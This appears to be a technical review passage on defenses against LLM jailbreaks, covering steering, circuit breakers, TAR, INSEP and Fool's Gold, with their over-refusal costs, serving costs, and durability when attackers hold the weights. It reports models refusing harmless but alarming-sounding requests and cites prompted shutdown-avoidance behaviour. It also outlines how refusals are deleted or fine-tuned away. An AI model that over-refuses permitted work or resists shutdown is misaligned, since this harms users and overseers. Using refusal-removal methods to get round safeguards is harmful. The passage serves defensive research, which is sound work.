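Researchers working to reduce over-refusal tried to preserve the model's refusal of harmful requests. They included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples and used partial orthogonalization, which removes the part of the over-refusal direction that overlaps with the direction for justified refusals. They chose the steering strength by how well it separated requests that only sound harmful from those that are.

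The tests of the steered models used MMLU, the hard subset of OR-Bench, and plain harmful requests. They also used 2,500 attacks, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the results for partial orthogonalization before and after steering. The safety scores are based on a classifier that rates how harmful the answers are, and 100 is safest.

| | OR-Bench prompts answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with a jailbreak |
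|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 100 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52 → 87 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 92 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 55 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The model answered more harmless questions, kept its general ability and still refused plain harmful requests, but it became easier to jailbreak. The other methods gave similar results. Across all five methods, the safety score under jailbreaks fell by 19 to 30 points on the larger Llama, 5 to 18 on Qwen, 8 to 15 on the smaller Llama and 10 to 16 on Gemma. The main exception to the preserved general ability was a vector trained directly on example answers, which cut Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points.

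A jailbroken request leaves less margin for error than a plain harmful one. In the toy example, a plain harmful request scored 6.6 along the refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses anything above 4, a weak jailbreak lowers the request's score to 4.5, and steering lowers every score by 1. The model still refuses the plain request, now at 5.6, but answers the jailbroken one, now at 3.5. Goyal and Daumé found some support for this account in Qwen, where harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix had activations much closer to those of harmless requests. They inspected these activations in a two-dimensional projection, so the evidence is only suggestive.

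They also point out that developers could tune the steering on jailbreak prompts, as AlphaSteer and AdaSteer do, but that steering tuned this way might not work against new attacks.

### Circuit breakers and questions that sound dangerous

Zou and colleagues found that adding circuit breakers to Llama-3-8B raised refusals of harmless WildChat requests from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. Soon after they released the model, outside researchers tested it on part of OR-Bench and found a rise from 4 to 38.5 percent. The outside researchers then ran the same models on 200 harmless English requests from WildChat and roughly reproduced the original result. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

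| | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 9.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A model with circuit breakers appears to refuse less often than Claude 3 Opus on WildChat but far more often on OR-Bench. One researcher discussing the results suggested that the retain set, which contains ordinary conversations and XSTest questions, might resemble WildChat more closely than OR-Bench. The researcher also asked whether ordinary requests should matter more than a benchmark built to provoke refusals.

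The tester read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused and concluded that most refusals had little to do with danger. Claude declined to write fiction about copyrighted characters, asked for clarification where the other models answered, or corrected a user who had mistaken it for an OpenAI model. The automatic grader also marked some ordinary answers as refusals. Circuit breakers did add refusals, such as declining to name websites with free ebooks, but these were a small part of the total. OR-Bench contains only requests that sound dangerous, so it measures the side effect more directly.

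The results are therefore compatible. If circuit breakers caused 34.5 points more refusals on sensitive-sounding requests and no more on other requests, a rise of 4 points overall would mean that about one WildChat request in nine sounded sensitive. That rise might be acceptable for a general chatbot, but the extra refusals could be much more frequent in a service that answers questions about medicines, law or computer security.

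The tester argued that the model had begun refusing harmless requests because they contained alarming words. It refused to help a user with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law", and to respond to a remark that a neighbor dealt drugs and liked guns. Another participant in the discussion replied that word matching couldn't be the whole explanation, since the model also refused a veiled request about killing a boss and harmful requests translated into French.

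Someone else saw no flaw in refusing oddly phrased requests, such as how to install Python without "illicit" activities. The tester replied that the easiest way to block more attacks is to refuse more of everything that sounds suspicious. Some of the drop in ASR may come from these added refusals, but nobody in the exchange measured how much. This possibility also weakens the earlier comparison between circuit breakers and probes. Zou and colleagues matched the two defenses on WildChat refusals, but the defenses could still have refused sensitive-sounding requests at very different rates.

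Training causes this because it changes the model's response to a whole region of activations, and the retain set protects only the parts it covers. In the earlier toy example, circuit breakers moved a harmful activation from (3, 4) to (8, −6), a change of (5, −10). Suppose training keeps an ordinary harmless activation at (1, 2) in place, and the adapter's effect is linear. A harmless question about poisons with an activation at (2, 3), halfway between the two, then moves half as far, to (4.5, −2). Its cosine similarity with its old position is only 0.17, so it is almost as disrupted as the harmful one. Real adapters aren't linear across many layers, but they can also change activations that lie between the harmful and retained ones.

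The same problem affects defenses that train on disturbed activations. In Chen and colleagues' test, LAT nearly quadrupled Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench, and ReFAT nearly tripled them.

### How developers can correct each kind of harm

Developers can lower a fixed vector's strength to regain some accuracy, but they lose some protection on every prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' two settings show. A gate or an input-dependent edit can improve this trade-off, but developers also have to tune its threshold or layers. TERM's failure at the last layer suggests that choosing the wrong layer can do more damage than steering too strongly. Adding a second vector to make the model refuse less is riskier than weakening the first, given Goyal and Daumé's results.

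To stop a trained defense from wrongly refusing certain questions, developers need to retrain it on new data that cover them. Zou and colleagues note that the method generally works better when the training data match the kinds of text developers want to block and keep. Retraining can correct refusals on a specific group of questions without weakening the defense everywhere, which lowering the steering strength can't do. But the original retain set already included XSTest, whose safe questions sound dangerous, and the model still refused more than a third of the OR-Bench prompts. Developers therefore need to test a retrained model on similar questions left out of the training data.

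If developers kept the trained defense as a separate adapter, they could also try running it at partial strength. This would weaken protection against attacks too, and no one has reported how it affects refusals on OR-Bench.

### What most papers leave out

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers and benchmarks on steering. Eight checked whether steering damaged general abilities, but each measured only one of fluency and benchmark scores. Only two looked at behavior close to the target, such as whether a model steered to refuse harmful requests still answered harmless ones. None tested whether that behavior held up under jailbreaks.

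Papers on jailbreak defenses test attacks but often lack a good test on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zou and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both trained on XSTest questions, so XSTest can't fully reveal the side effects of their methods. General benchmarks are a poor substitute. For example, ReFAT caused extra refusals on OR-Bench, but its own paper reported almost no change in MMLU scores.

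Evidence is also lacking on garbled answers to ordinary requests, especially for circuit breakers. For a published subset of Cui and colleagues' benchmark, with answers from 26 models, a program searches each answer for refusal phrases, so a meaningless reply without one would count as a proper answer. Assogba and colleagues measured a large loss of fluency with circuit breakers, but they rated answers to harmful requests.

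Averages also don't show which users a defense leaves worse off. Dang and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B's answers to 550 harmless, sensitive-sounding prompts with and without TERM. The defense removed refusals on 1.6 percent of the prompts and introduced new ones on 6.0 percent. Of 650 attack prompts, 15.9 percent worked only without TERM, and 8.6 percent worked only with it.

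## What each costs to serve and maintain

Steering adds overhead to every token it edits, and the amount depends more on the software that runs the model than on the extra arithmetic. A weight-based defense takes work before deployment, but once developers merge the changes into the weights, the model does as many calculations per token as before. This is why Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as adding no computational burden in use.

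### The arithmetic

For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With 7 billion parameters, that comes to about 14 billion operations. Steering at one layer adds a vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes 4,096 additions:

4,096 / 14,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000003, or 0.00003 percent

Steering also adds very little memory traffic. The speed at which a model generates text depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights from memory. At two bytes per number, the weights take up 14 gigabytes and the steering vector 8 kilobytes.

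Other runtime defenses do more work. The table gives rough counts per token for a single layer of the same model.

| | Operations | Share of the model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fixed vector | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Comparing the activation with a condition vector (CAST) | 16,000 | 0.0001% |
| Small neural probe | 530,000 | 0.004% |
| Full matrix that computes a new vector (AlphaSteer) | 34 million | 0.24% |
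| Running a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 1.1 billion | 7.7% |

Zou and colleagues trained the probe, which has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Only the autoencoder would slow the model noticeably, and CC-Delta avoids that slowdown by using a precomputed vector.

### Measured delays

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues timed a model on 100 exam questions using one H100, a data-center GPU. They averaged three runs and excluded the time the model took to read the prompt. The model took about 10 milliseconds per token without steering and about 15 with a vector added at every new token.

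By the arithmetic, the addition should have taken about 3 nanoseconds. The measured delay is more than a million times longer, so nearly all of it must come from the software. Belitsky and colleagues steered with a Python library built on Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used research toolkit. Such libraries usually rely on a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. A GPU works fastest when it receives a long sequence of operations at once, with several fused together, and a hook breaks up that sequence in every forward pass.

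A gate can add a second delay if the code copies the similarity score back from the GPU before deciding whether to steer, because the GPU may sit idle while it waits. Developers can avoid this by always adding the vector, multiplied by 1 to steer and by 0 otherwise. This also lets one batch contain both steered and unsteered requests.

Hooks may not explain the whole delay, because the gap grew when the GPU handled 16 requests at a time, and a fixed pause per forward pass would not grow. Belitsky and colleagues attribute the delay to intervening at every step and don't break it down further. Their 5 milliseconds is best read as the delay in one research setup. A provider that builds the addition into the model's own code, or stores the vector as a bias, should see a delay much closer to what the arithmetic implies.

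Whether steering uses less GPU time than training depends on the delay it adds per token. A delay of 5 milliseconds per token adds up to 20 minutes, the GPU time circuit breakers took to train, after 240,000 tokens, or 800 answers of 300 tokens each. At 3 nanoseconds per token, it would take 400 billion tokens. These figures are rough because Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on a different GPU, an A100.

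Another way to avoid the delay is to edit the model's stored data once, before it starts writing. Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to look up information. The software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Belitsky and colleagues add a vector to the keys and values of one prompt token at every layer, then let the model run normally. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering.

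The cache steering paper used the method to make small models reason step by step, and does not show that it can produce refusals. Its results also show that time per token is an incomplete measure. Cache steering lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's answers from an average of 156 tokens to 297, so each answer would take nearly twice as long at the same speed. Steering toward refusal would usually shorten answers, because refusals tend to be short.

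In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) edit the activations of only a few prompt tokens and report that this adds 37 times less computation than steering every token. The additions take almost no time either way, so the main benefit is that no steering code runs while the model writes. But they had to train vectors for this purpose, and report that ordinary steering vectors can't simply be moved to a few prompt tokens. Their task was to make a model mention a chosen concept. Steering every token at full strength best withstood prompts telling the model to avoid the concept, which is a drawback of steering only a few tokens for a defender.

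### Prefix caching

Many requests to the same service begin with the same text, such as long instructions from the provider. With prefix caching, serving software can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them for later requests. The engine vLLM, for example, divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens, computes a fingerprint (a hash) for each block, and reuses the stored keys and values when the fingerprints match.

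*PrefixBench-H100* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured the benefit of prefix caching with a 7-billion-parameter model. When requests shared their first 8,192 tokens, caching cut the median wait for the first token from 345 to 53 milliseconds in the vLLM engine and from 306 to 58 milliseconds in TensorRT-LLM. Both engines now turn caching on by default.

Steering the prompt complicates the reuse of stored keys and values. If the code adds a vector after layer 12, every later layer computes different keys and values for the same text, so those stored under one steering setting are wrong for any other. The fingerprint therefore has to include the steering setting as well as the text. Otherwise, a request that should be steered could reuse keys and values from an unsteered one, and the defense would be partly missing.

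Each setting then needs its own copy of the shared text. In Llama-3-8B, the keys and values take up about 131 kilobytes per token, so a prefix of 8,192 tokens needs about 1.07 gigabytes. A GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory that also holds the model's 16 gigabytes of weights has room for about 70 copies. Two or three settings would take up little of that space, but a separate strength for every customer could fill it. The engine would then have to discard copies and compute them again, which would take hundreds of milliseconds each time. Shewale and colleagues filled the memory with a 32-billion-parameter model but could not with a 7-billion-parameter one.

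Steering only the answer leaves the prompt's keys and values the same at every steering setting. But in a conversation, each answer becomes part of the next prompt. If the engine discards the answer's keys and values and recomputes them without steering, the model continues from a slightly different state.

Steering the first few tokens of a prompt changes everything computed after them, so the whole shared prefix needs a separate copy, while steering only the last few leaves the prefix intact. Bao and colleagues tested both with a budget of four tokens. The table gives their overall score, which runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well an answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads.

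| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last four tokens | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Every token, including the answer | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The placement that suits caching did almost as well on the smallest model and clearly worse on the 9-billion one.

A gate that averages activations over the whole prompt would be missing those for cached tokens, because the engine skips the forward pass for these tokens and the cache holds their keys and values but not the residual stream. A gate that reads only the last token would still work, because the engine has to process that token to predict the next one.

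A weight-based defense avoids all of this if developers merge it into the weights, because every request then uses the same model. If the provider keeps it as an adapter and turns it on only for some requests, the cache needs separate copies, as it does for steering.

### Extra models and extra passes

Xu and colleagues measured the extra tokens, memory and time that each of the five defenses in the Security Cube benchmark uses compared with the undefended model.

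| | Extra tokens | Extra memory (GB) | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 87 | 0 | 1.36 |
| LlamaGuard (classifier) | 636 | 15.3 | 0.82 |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5.9 | 3.23 |
| Aligner (rewrites answers) | 2,279 | 5.9 | 29.68 |

The order is plausible at the extremes, since Aligner generates a new answer after the model's first, while circuit breakers need no extra step. The smaller differences are harder to trust. A merged circuit-breaker model does the same calculations as the original, so its 0.21 seconds probably reflect longer answers, an unmerged adapter or ordinary variation between runs. The reminder's 1.36 seconds also look too long. In Shewale and colleagues' test, vLLM took about 67 milliseconds longer to read 2,048 more tokens, so the reminder's 87 tokens should take about 3 milliseconds.

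Xu and colleagues don't state the hardware, the batch size or the serving software. The times are differences per request, so they include both the time the defense takes and the effect of any change in the length of the answer. They can't be converted into a delay per token or used to work out how many users a server could handle at once. The average time a filter adds also depends on the traffic, because blocking a harmful prompt saves the time the model would have spent answering it.

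Hidden State Guard needs extra memory because it runs a second model to obtain hidden states. A probe on the model that is already answering would need no second model and, by the arithmetic above, almost no extra calculation. Zou and colleagues tested how well such probes stop attacks but did not time them. Like Belitsky and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, they did not measure a defense on a commercial service.

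### Building and retesting a defense

Defenses of both kinds are usually specific to one model. In their survey, Xu and colleagues classify all seven defenses that rely on fine-tuning as model-specific, along with three of the four that act inside the model while it runs.

Moving a trained defense to a new model may require changing the training setup as well as training again. For a Mistral model that reads images, Zou and colleagues targeted only layer 16 instead of their usual two layers and put the adapter in layers 14 to 16. They also had to generate new harmful examples with images. Compute varies widely between methods. ReFAT needs a few passes per step, while the triplet defense takes 12 hours.

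Steering needs a new vector for each model because activations differ between models, and most of the work is choosing the vector's strength. Bao and colleagues note that the best strength varies from vector to vector, and that the usual search for it requires hundreds of sampled answers for each vector. They train the strength together with the direction, so developers search for good training settings once per layer of a model and reuse them for later vectors. Methods based on sparse autoencoders also need an autoencoder for the model, and Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that ready-made ones exist for only a few model families.

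*Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that the components that control refusal depend on how developers trained the model, so a vector may also work less well after an update to the same model. An old adapter may likewise work less well on new weights.

Testing a defense can take far more time and computation than preparing either kind. Xu and colleagues measured 13 attacks on Llama-3-8B, which together took about 39 minutes and 744,000 tokens per harmful request. Running all 13 on their 200 requests, one after another, would therefore take about 130 hours and 149 million tokens, compared with 20 minutes to train circuit breakers. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Attacks that stop when they succeed would run longer against a model that resists them.

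For a quicker first check, developers can run the two fastest attacks, which reverse text or hide the request in code and would take about 80 minutes for all 200 requests. But these attacks use fixed templates, so they give little information about an attacker who adapts. A provider that serves several steering strengths has to test each one, because each behaves like a different model. Circuit breakers need an extra check because their refusals can be gibberish. Zou and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and also measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, to count gibberish replies as refusals.

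### Responding to a new jailbreak

When a new jailbreak appears, a provider using runtime steering can raise the steering strength or lower a gate's threshold. The change can take effect on the next request unless the vector is stored as a bias. Skipping a full retest is risky, though, because a small increase in strength can make the model refuse far more harmless requests, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. A stronger vector also can't help if the jailbreak gets past the gate, in which case developers need new examples and a new test.

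If a jailbreak gets past circuit breakers by drawing out a kind of harm that the training data left out, developers can add examples of it and retrain. If it draws out a familiar harm in new wording, the method should already cover it, and developers can't tell from the failure what to add. To find out, they would have to compare the activations of the new answers with those in the training set. Chua and colleagues found that answers to code attacks form a separate cluster, which suggests adding harmful answers written as code.

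A provider could steer or filter while it retrains. It would then have to recompute any steering vector for the retrained model, because training against harmful representations shifts the directions the vector relies on.

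## When the attacker holds the weights

Runtime steering is code in the software that serves a model, and whoever runs the weights chooses that software. An attacker with a copy of the weights can therefore run the model without steering. Steering protects a model only while the defender serves it, unless the developer has stored the steering vector in the weights as a bias.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorized steerability (how reliably a model's builders can change its behavior) from unauthorized steerability (how easily attackers can). With open-weight models the two tend to go together, because the tools that let builders adjust a model work just as well for anyone else. Hoscilowicz concludes that the only widely deployed way to have the first without the second is to keep the weights private and sell access through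 an API.

### Four kinds of access

| | Who runs the model | Does the steering code run? | Can the attacker change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API access | Provider | Yes | No |
| API with fine-tuning | Provider | Yes | Indirectly, through training data |
| Published weights | Anyone | Only if the user wants it | Yes |
| Stolen weights | The thief | Only if the thief wants it | Yes |

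**Chat or API access.** A customer who can only send prompts can't change the serving code, so steering and weight-based defenses both apply to every request. The provider can also filter prompts, watch for misuse and close accounts. Attackers can still steer the model through prompts when the weights are private. In Hoscilowicz's test, 82 percent of Qwen3-30B's answers showed behaviors such as avoiding shutdown when a short instruction in the prompt encouraged them, compared with 3 percent when the instruction forbade them.

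**API with fine-tuning.** Some providers let customers upload training data, then train a custom copy of the model and serve it. The provider still controls the serving code, so it can run steering and recompute the vector and threshold for each custom model. For this reason, Glass and colleagues prefer runtime steering to an edit stored in the weights wherever the provider can run steering code. This situation favors steering most, because the customer's training could undo a defense merged into the weights. However, a refusal vector is less effective if the customer's data has damaged the model's ability to refuse.

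Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Only defenses inside the weights reach those users, who are free to retrain or edit the weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, would in principle let people run a model without being able to alter it, but Hoscilowicz notes that it is still orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

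Someone who steals a model's weights has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. The stolen model may be less protected, though, if the provider relied on steering and filters and built little protection into the weights. Keeping circuit breakers in a separate adapter, so that the server can switch them on and off, creates the same problem because the base weights are stored undefended. Merging the defense into every stored copy avoids this, but the provider can then no longer switch it off, even if no theft ever happens.

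### Do defenses in the weights last?

Once developers merge circuit breakers, LAT or ReFAT into a model's weights, anyone who downloads the model also gets the defense. But they can keep training the model, and further training may remove a defense that came from training.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on all the data, and the others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach the subject. Their strong filter dropped about 8 percent of the web pages by removing any document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless.

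They measured the knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological weapons but not hazardous themselves. A model can score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent by guessing, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an average over four general benchmarks in the last row.

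| | No filter | Strong filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General ability | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

For comparison, they trained circuit breakers into the unfiltered model, with and without LAT. These models had no refusal training, so the circuit breakers had to suppress knowledge rather than protect a refusal. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breakers did about equally well. They then disturbed the models' activations to draw out correct answers. Circuit breakers with LAT held up better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but filtering held up better when the model rated each answer separately.

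O'Brien and colleagues then continued training the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working, with or without LAT, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that downloads a model with circuit breakers and trains it further on its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

The filtered models resisted training on text about the dangerous subject itself for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They lasted more than ten times as long as defenses added after pretraining, which usually failed within several hundred steps in earlier studies. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining good training text, and note that building the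 WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000.

Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect a model that already exists. One of these models took about 15,600 GPU hours to train, compared with 20 minutes for circuit breakers.

It isn't clear how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and rewrote some of their attention matrices in a form that left the models' outputs the same. This reversed the ranking, making the unfiltered model slower to recover than the strongly filtered one. This can happen because attention multiplies learned numbers together, and different numbers can give the same product. For example, 2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 both equal 6, but one small step of gradient descent changes the product about 31 times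 as much in the second case. The number of training steps a model resists therefore depends partly on how its weights are arranged, and is an unreliable measure of what it doesn't know.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) train a model on filtered data, but between ordinary training steps they add steps that deliberately raise its error on the unwanted text, which in their tests was medical. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way then needed over 20 times as much medical text as one protected by filtering alone.

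### Knowledge and refusal

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a short passage at hand, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the passage. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, so the two defenses complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could give only trusted customers access to a restricted database.

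Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They speculate that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request don't depend on precise knowledge.

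Anyone who holds an open-weight model can delete its tendency to refuse with a simple edit to the weights, after which it answers from whatever knowledge it has. A defense for published weights can therefore try to keep harmful knowledge out of the model or make the refusals harder to delete, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) tried both with one method, called TAR. During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. For knowledge, this worked much better than earlier methods. Llama-3-8B scored 70.5 percent on the biosecurity questions without a defense. RMU cut that to 31.2, but the score rose back to an average of 64.9 across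 26 fine-tuning attacks. With TAR, the score was 28.1 before the attacks and averaged 35.2 after them, though accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3 to 54.7 percent.

The gain for refusal was smaller. The table gives the average ASR after five fine-tuning attacks, with each model's MT-Bench score before them.

| | ASR after fine-tuning (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.5 | 8.1 |
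| Llama-3-8B with RR | 84.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B with TAR | 63.9 | 6.3 |

RR resists jailbreak prompts far better than the original Llama-3 but did worse after fine-tuning. TAR did best but still answered most harmful requests. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) later showed that attackers could get past TAR without fine-tuning, because it left much of the harmful knowledge in the model.

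### Writing steering into the published weights

A developer can include steering in a downloadable model by storing it in the weights, either as a bias or as an edit to the matrices. Glass and colleagues tested whether matrix edits survive ordinary further training. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to refuse less and, in separate edits, to give shorter answers.

They then trained each edited model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning ran for 1,024 steps and taught the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps and rewarded answers that a separate model scored highly. Neither method was meant to undo the edits. The table gives averages over the five models.

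| | Original | After the edit | Then supervised fine-tuning | Or reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |
| Length of answer (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69 percent of the edit's effect on refusal, even though only about 0.1 percent of its examples contained a refusal. Reinforcement learning undid 2 percent. The shorter answers lasted better, and Glass and colleagues point out that few examples in the data favored long ones. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B kept 56 percent of the effect on refusal, while SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original refusal rate.

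Training reversed at most 0.79 percent of the edit, even where the behavior returned, so the models must have learned to refuse in some other way. A developer can't confirm that steering still works by checking that the edit remains in the weights, and Glass and colleagues recommend testing the model's behavior after any further training.

Their edit weakened refusal, whereas a defender would want to strengthen it. The models in this experiment were returning to a behavior they had already learned, which may be easier than learning to override a stronger refusal. But ordinary training data consist almost entirely of helpful answers, which could undo the strengthened refusal just as a few refusals undid the weakening. Nobody has reported testing this. Either way, strengthened refusal is unlikely to withstand a deliberate attacker, since Glass and colleagues regard it as a known property of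 open-weight models that targeted fine-tuning can remove all their safety behavior.

### Hiding the refusal direction

To delete refusals, an attacker first has to estimate the refusal direction. Defenses such as ReFAT leave harmful and harmless activations easy to tell apart, so the attacker can estimate a new direction from the defended model. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model so that this estimate is of little use to the attacker.

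Their measure of how far apart the groups are is

d = (difference between the mean scores)² / (sum of the two variances)

where each activation's score is its position along the estimated direction. In the toy example the harmful prompts scored 6.6 and 6.2 and the harmless ones 1.6 and 1.2. The means differ by 5 and each variance is 0.04, so d is 25 / 0.08 = 312.5. Suppose training changes the scores to 4.2 and 3.4 for the harmful prompts and 3.8 and 3.0 for the harmless ones. The means then differ by only 0.4, each variance is 0.16, and d falls to 0.5. Shrinking every score by half would leave d unchanged, so the model can't lower it just by making its activations smaller.

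At each step, the code picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to separate, recomputes the direction, and updates a LoRA adapter to lower d. Lowering d alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so the loss has three more terms. These train the model to reproduce the original model's refusals, to reproduce the original's helpful answers, and to refuse even when the answer already begins with a compliant phrase.

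Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four attacks that edit the weights, plus prefilling. The other defenses were RR, LAT and ReFAT; ART and AMRA, which also aim to stop the deletion of refusals; and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning. The overall score is the product of one minus the average harm score, the lowest of three measures of answer quality, and the share of MMLU accuracy the model kept. In the table, "direct answers" is the share of replies that address the question, and the harm column is the mean of the paper's results for the five attacks. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 100.

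| | Harm, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless requests answered | Direct answers | Overall score, mean of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50.4 | 94.9 | 98.7 | 46.9 |
| INSEP | 7.5 | 93.6 | 99.5 | 79.9 |
| RR | 51.7 | 95.0 | 98.7 | 56.3 |
| ART | 35.1 | 94.2 | 96.6 | 55.6 |
| LAT | 35.5 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Booster | 38.2 | 94.9 | 98.4 | 47.4 |
| ReFAT | 69.6 | 96.1 | 98.8 | 39.1 |
| AMRA | 6.3 | 67.0 | 52.7 | 37.8 |

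AMRA has the lowest harm on Qwen, but about half its replies don't address the question, which is why the overall score includes quality. Surprisingly, ReFAT did worse than no defense on five of the eight models, although it resisted removal of the refusal direction well in its own paper.

The settings may partly explain this. Brugere and colleagues retrained every defense at its published defaults, mostly on models that the defenses' developers had not used. On Qwen, ReFAT's harm score under prefilling was 52.8, compared with 10.1 for the undefended model. Prefilling doesn't act on the refusal direction, so this retraining seems to have weakened refusal in general. RR at its defaults performed almost the same as no defense on Qwen, perhaps because its usual 150 steps are too few for newer models. A search for better settings raised the competing defenses' scores by up to 0.32 on a scale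 from 0 to 1. The best of them on Qwen, RR, reached 0.763, which is below the 0.776 that INSEP scored against its worst attack.

The test also favored INSEP, the only defense in it that trains against prefilling. The attackers' prompts largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, although Brugere and colleagues report that it also held up when the attacker used unrelated ones. They didn't test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the defended model, or harmful fine-tuning, where RR failed in Tamirisa and colleagues' experiment.

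INSEP may also be hard to combine with gated steering, because it trains away part of the difference in activations that a gate relies on. A provider that used INSEP in case its weights were stolen might therefore make its own gate less accurate.

### Spoiling what the attacker obtains

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in deleting the refusals. The method trains the model to respond normally before the deletion and to give fluent, detailed but wrong answers to hazardous requests afterward. The knowledge stays in the weights, but the wrong answers are meant to make the altered model too unreliable to use. Russinovich notes that earlier deceptive defenses ran outside the weights, where an attacker could discard them.

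The training code simulates the deletion and rewards wrong answers in that state. Other loss terms preserve the intact model's refusals and ordinary answers. To check that the simulation matters, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase instead of wrong answers. With the simulation, the marker appeared in 0.55 percent of the intact model's replies and 99.98 percent of replies after an actual deletion. Without the simulation, it appeared in 78.31 percent of the intact model's replies, and the deletion reduced that to 0.14 percent.

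Seven of eight models met the targets set in advance. A judge model marked an answer as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written. The table shows four of the seven, all after their refusals were deleted. The last column is the share of 24 requests for which an attacker could assemble a fully correct answer by combining 64 sampled replies.

| | Fatally flawed answers, no defense (%) | Fatally flawed answers, defended (%) | Fully correct after 64 samples, defended (%) |
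|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 | 8.3 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 | 25.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 | no valid test |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 | 62.5 |

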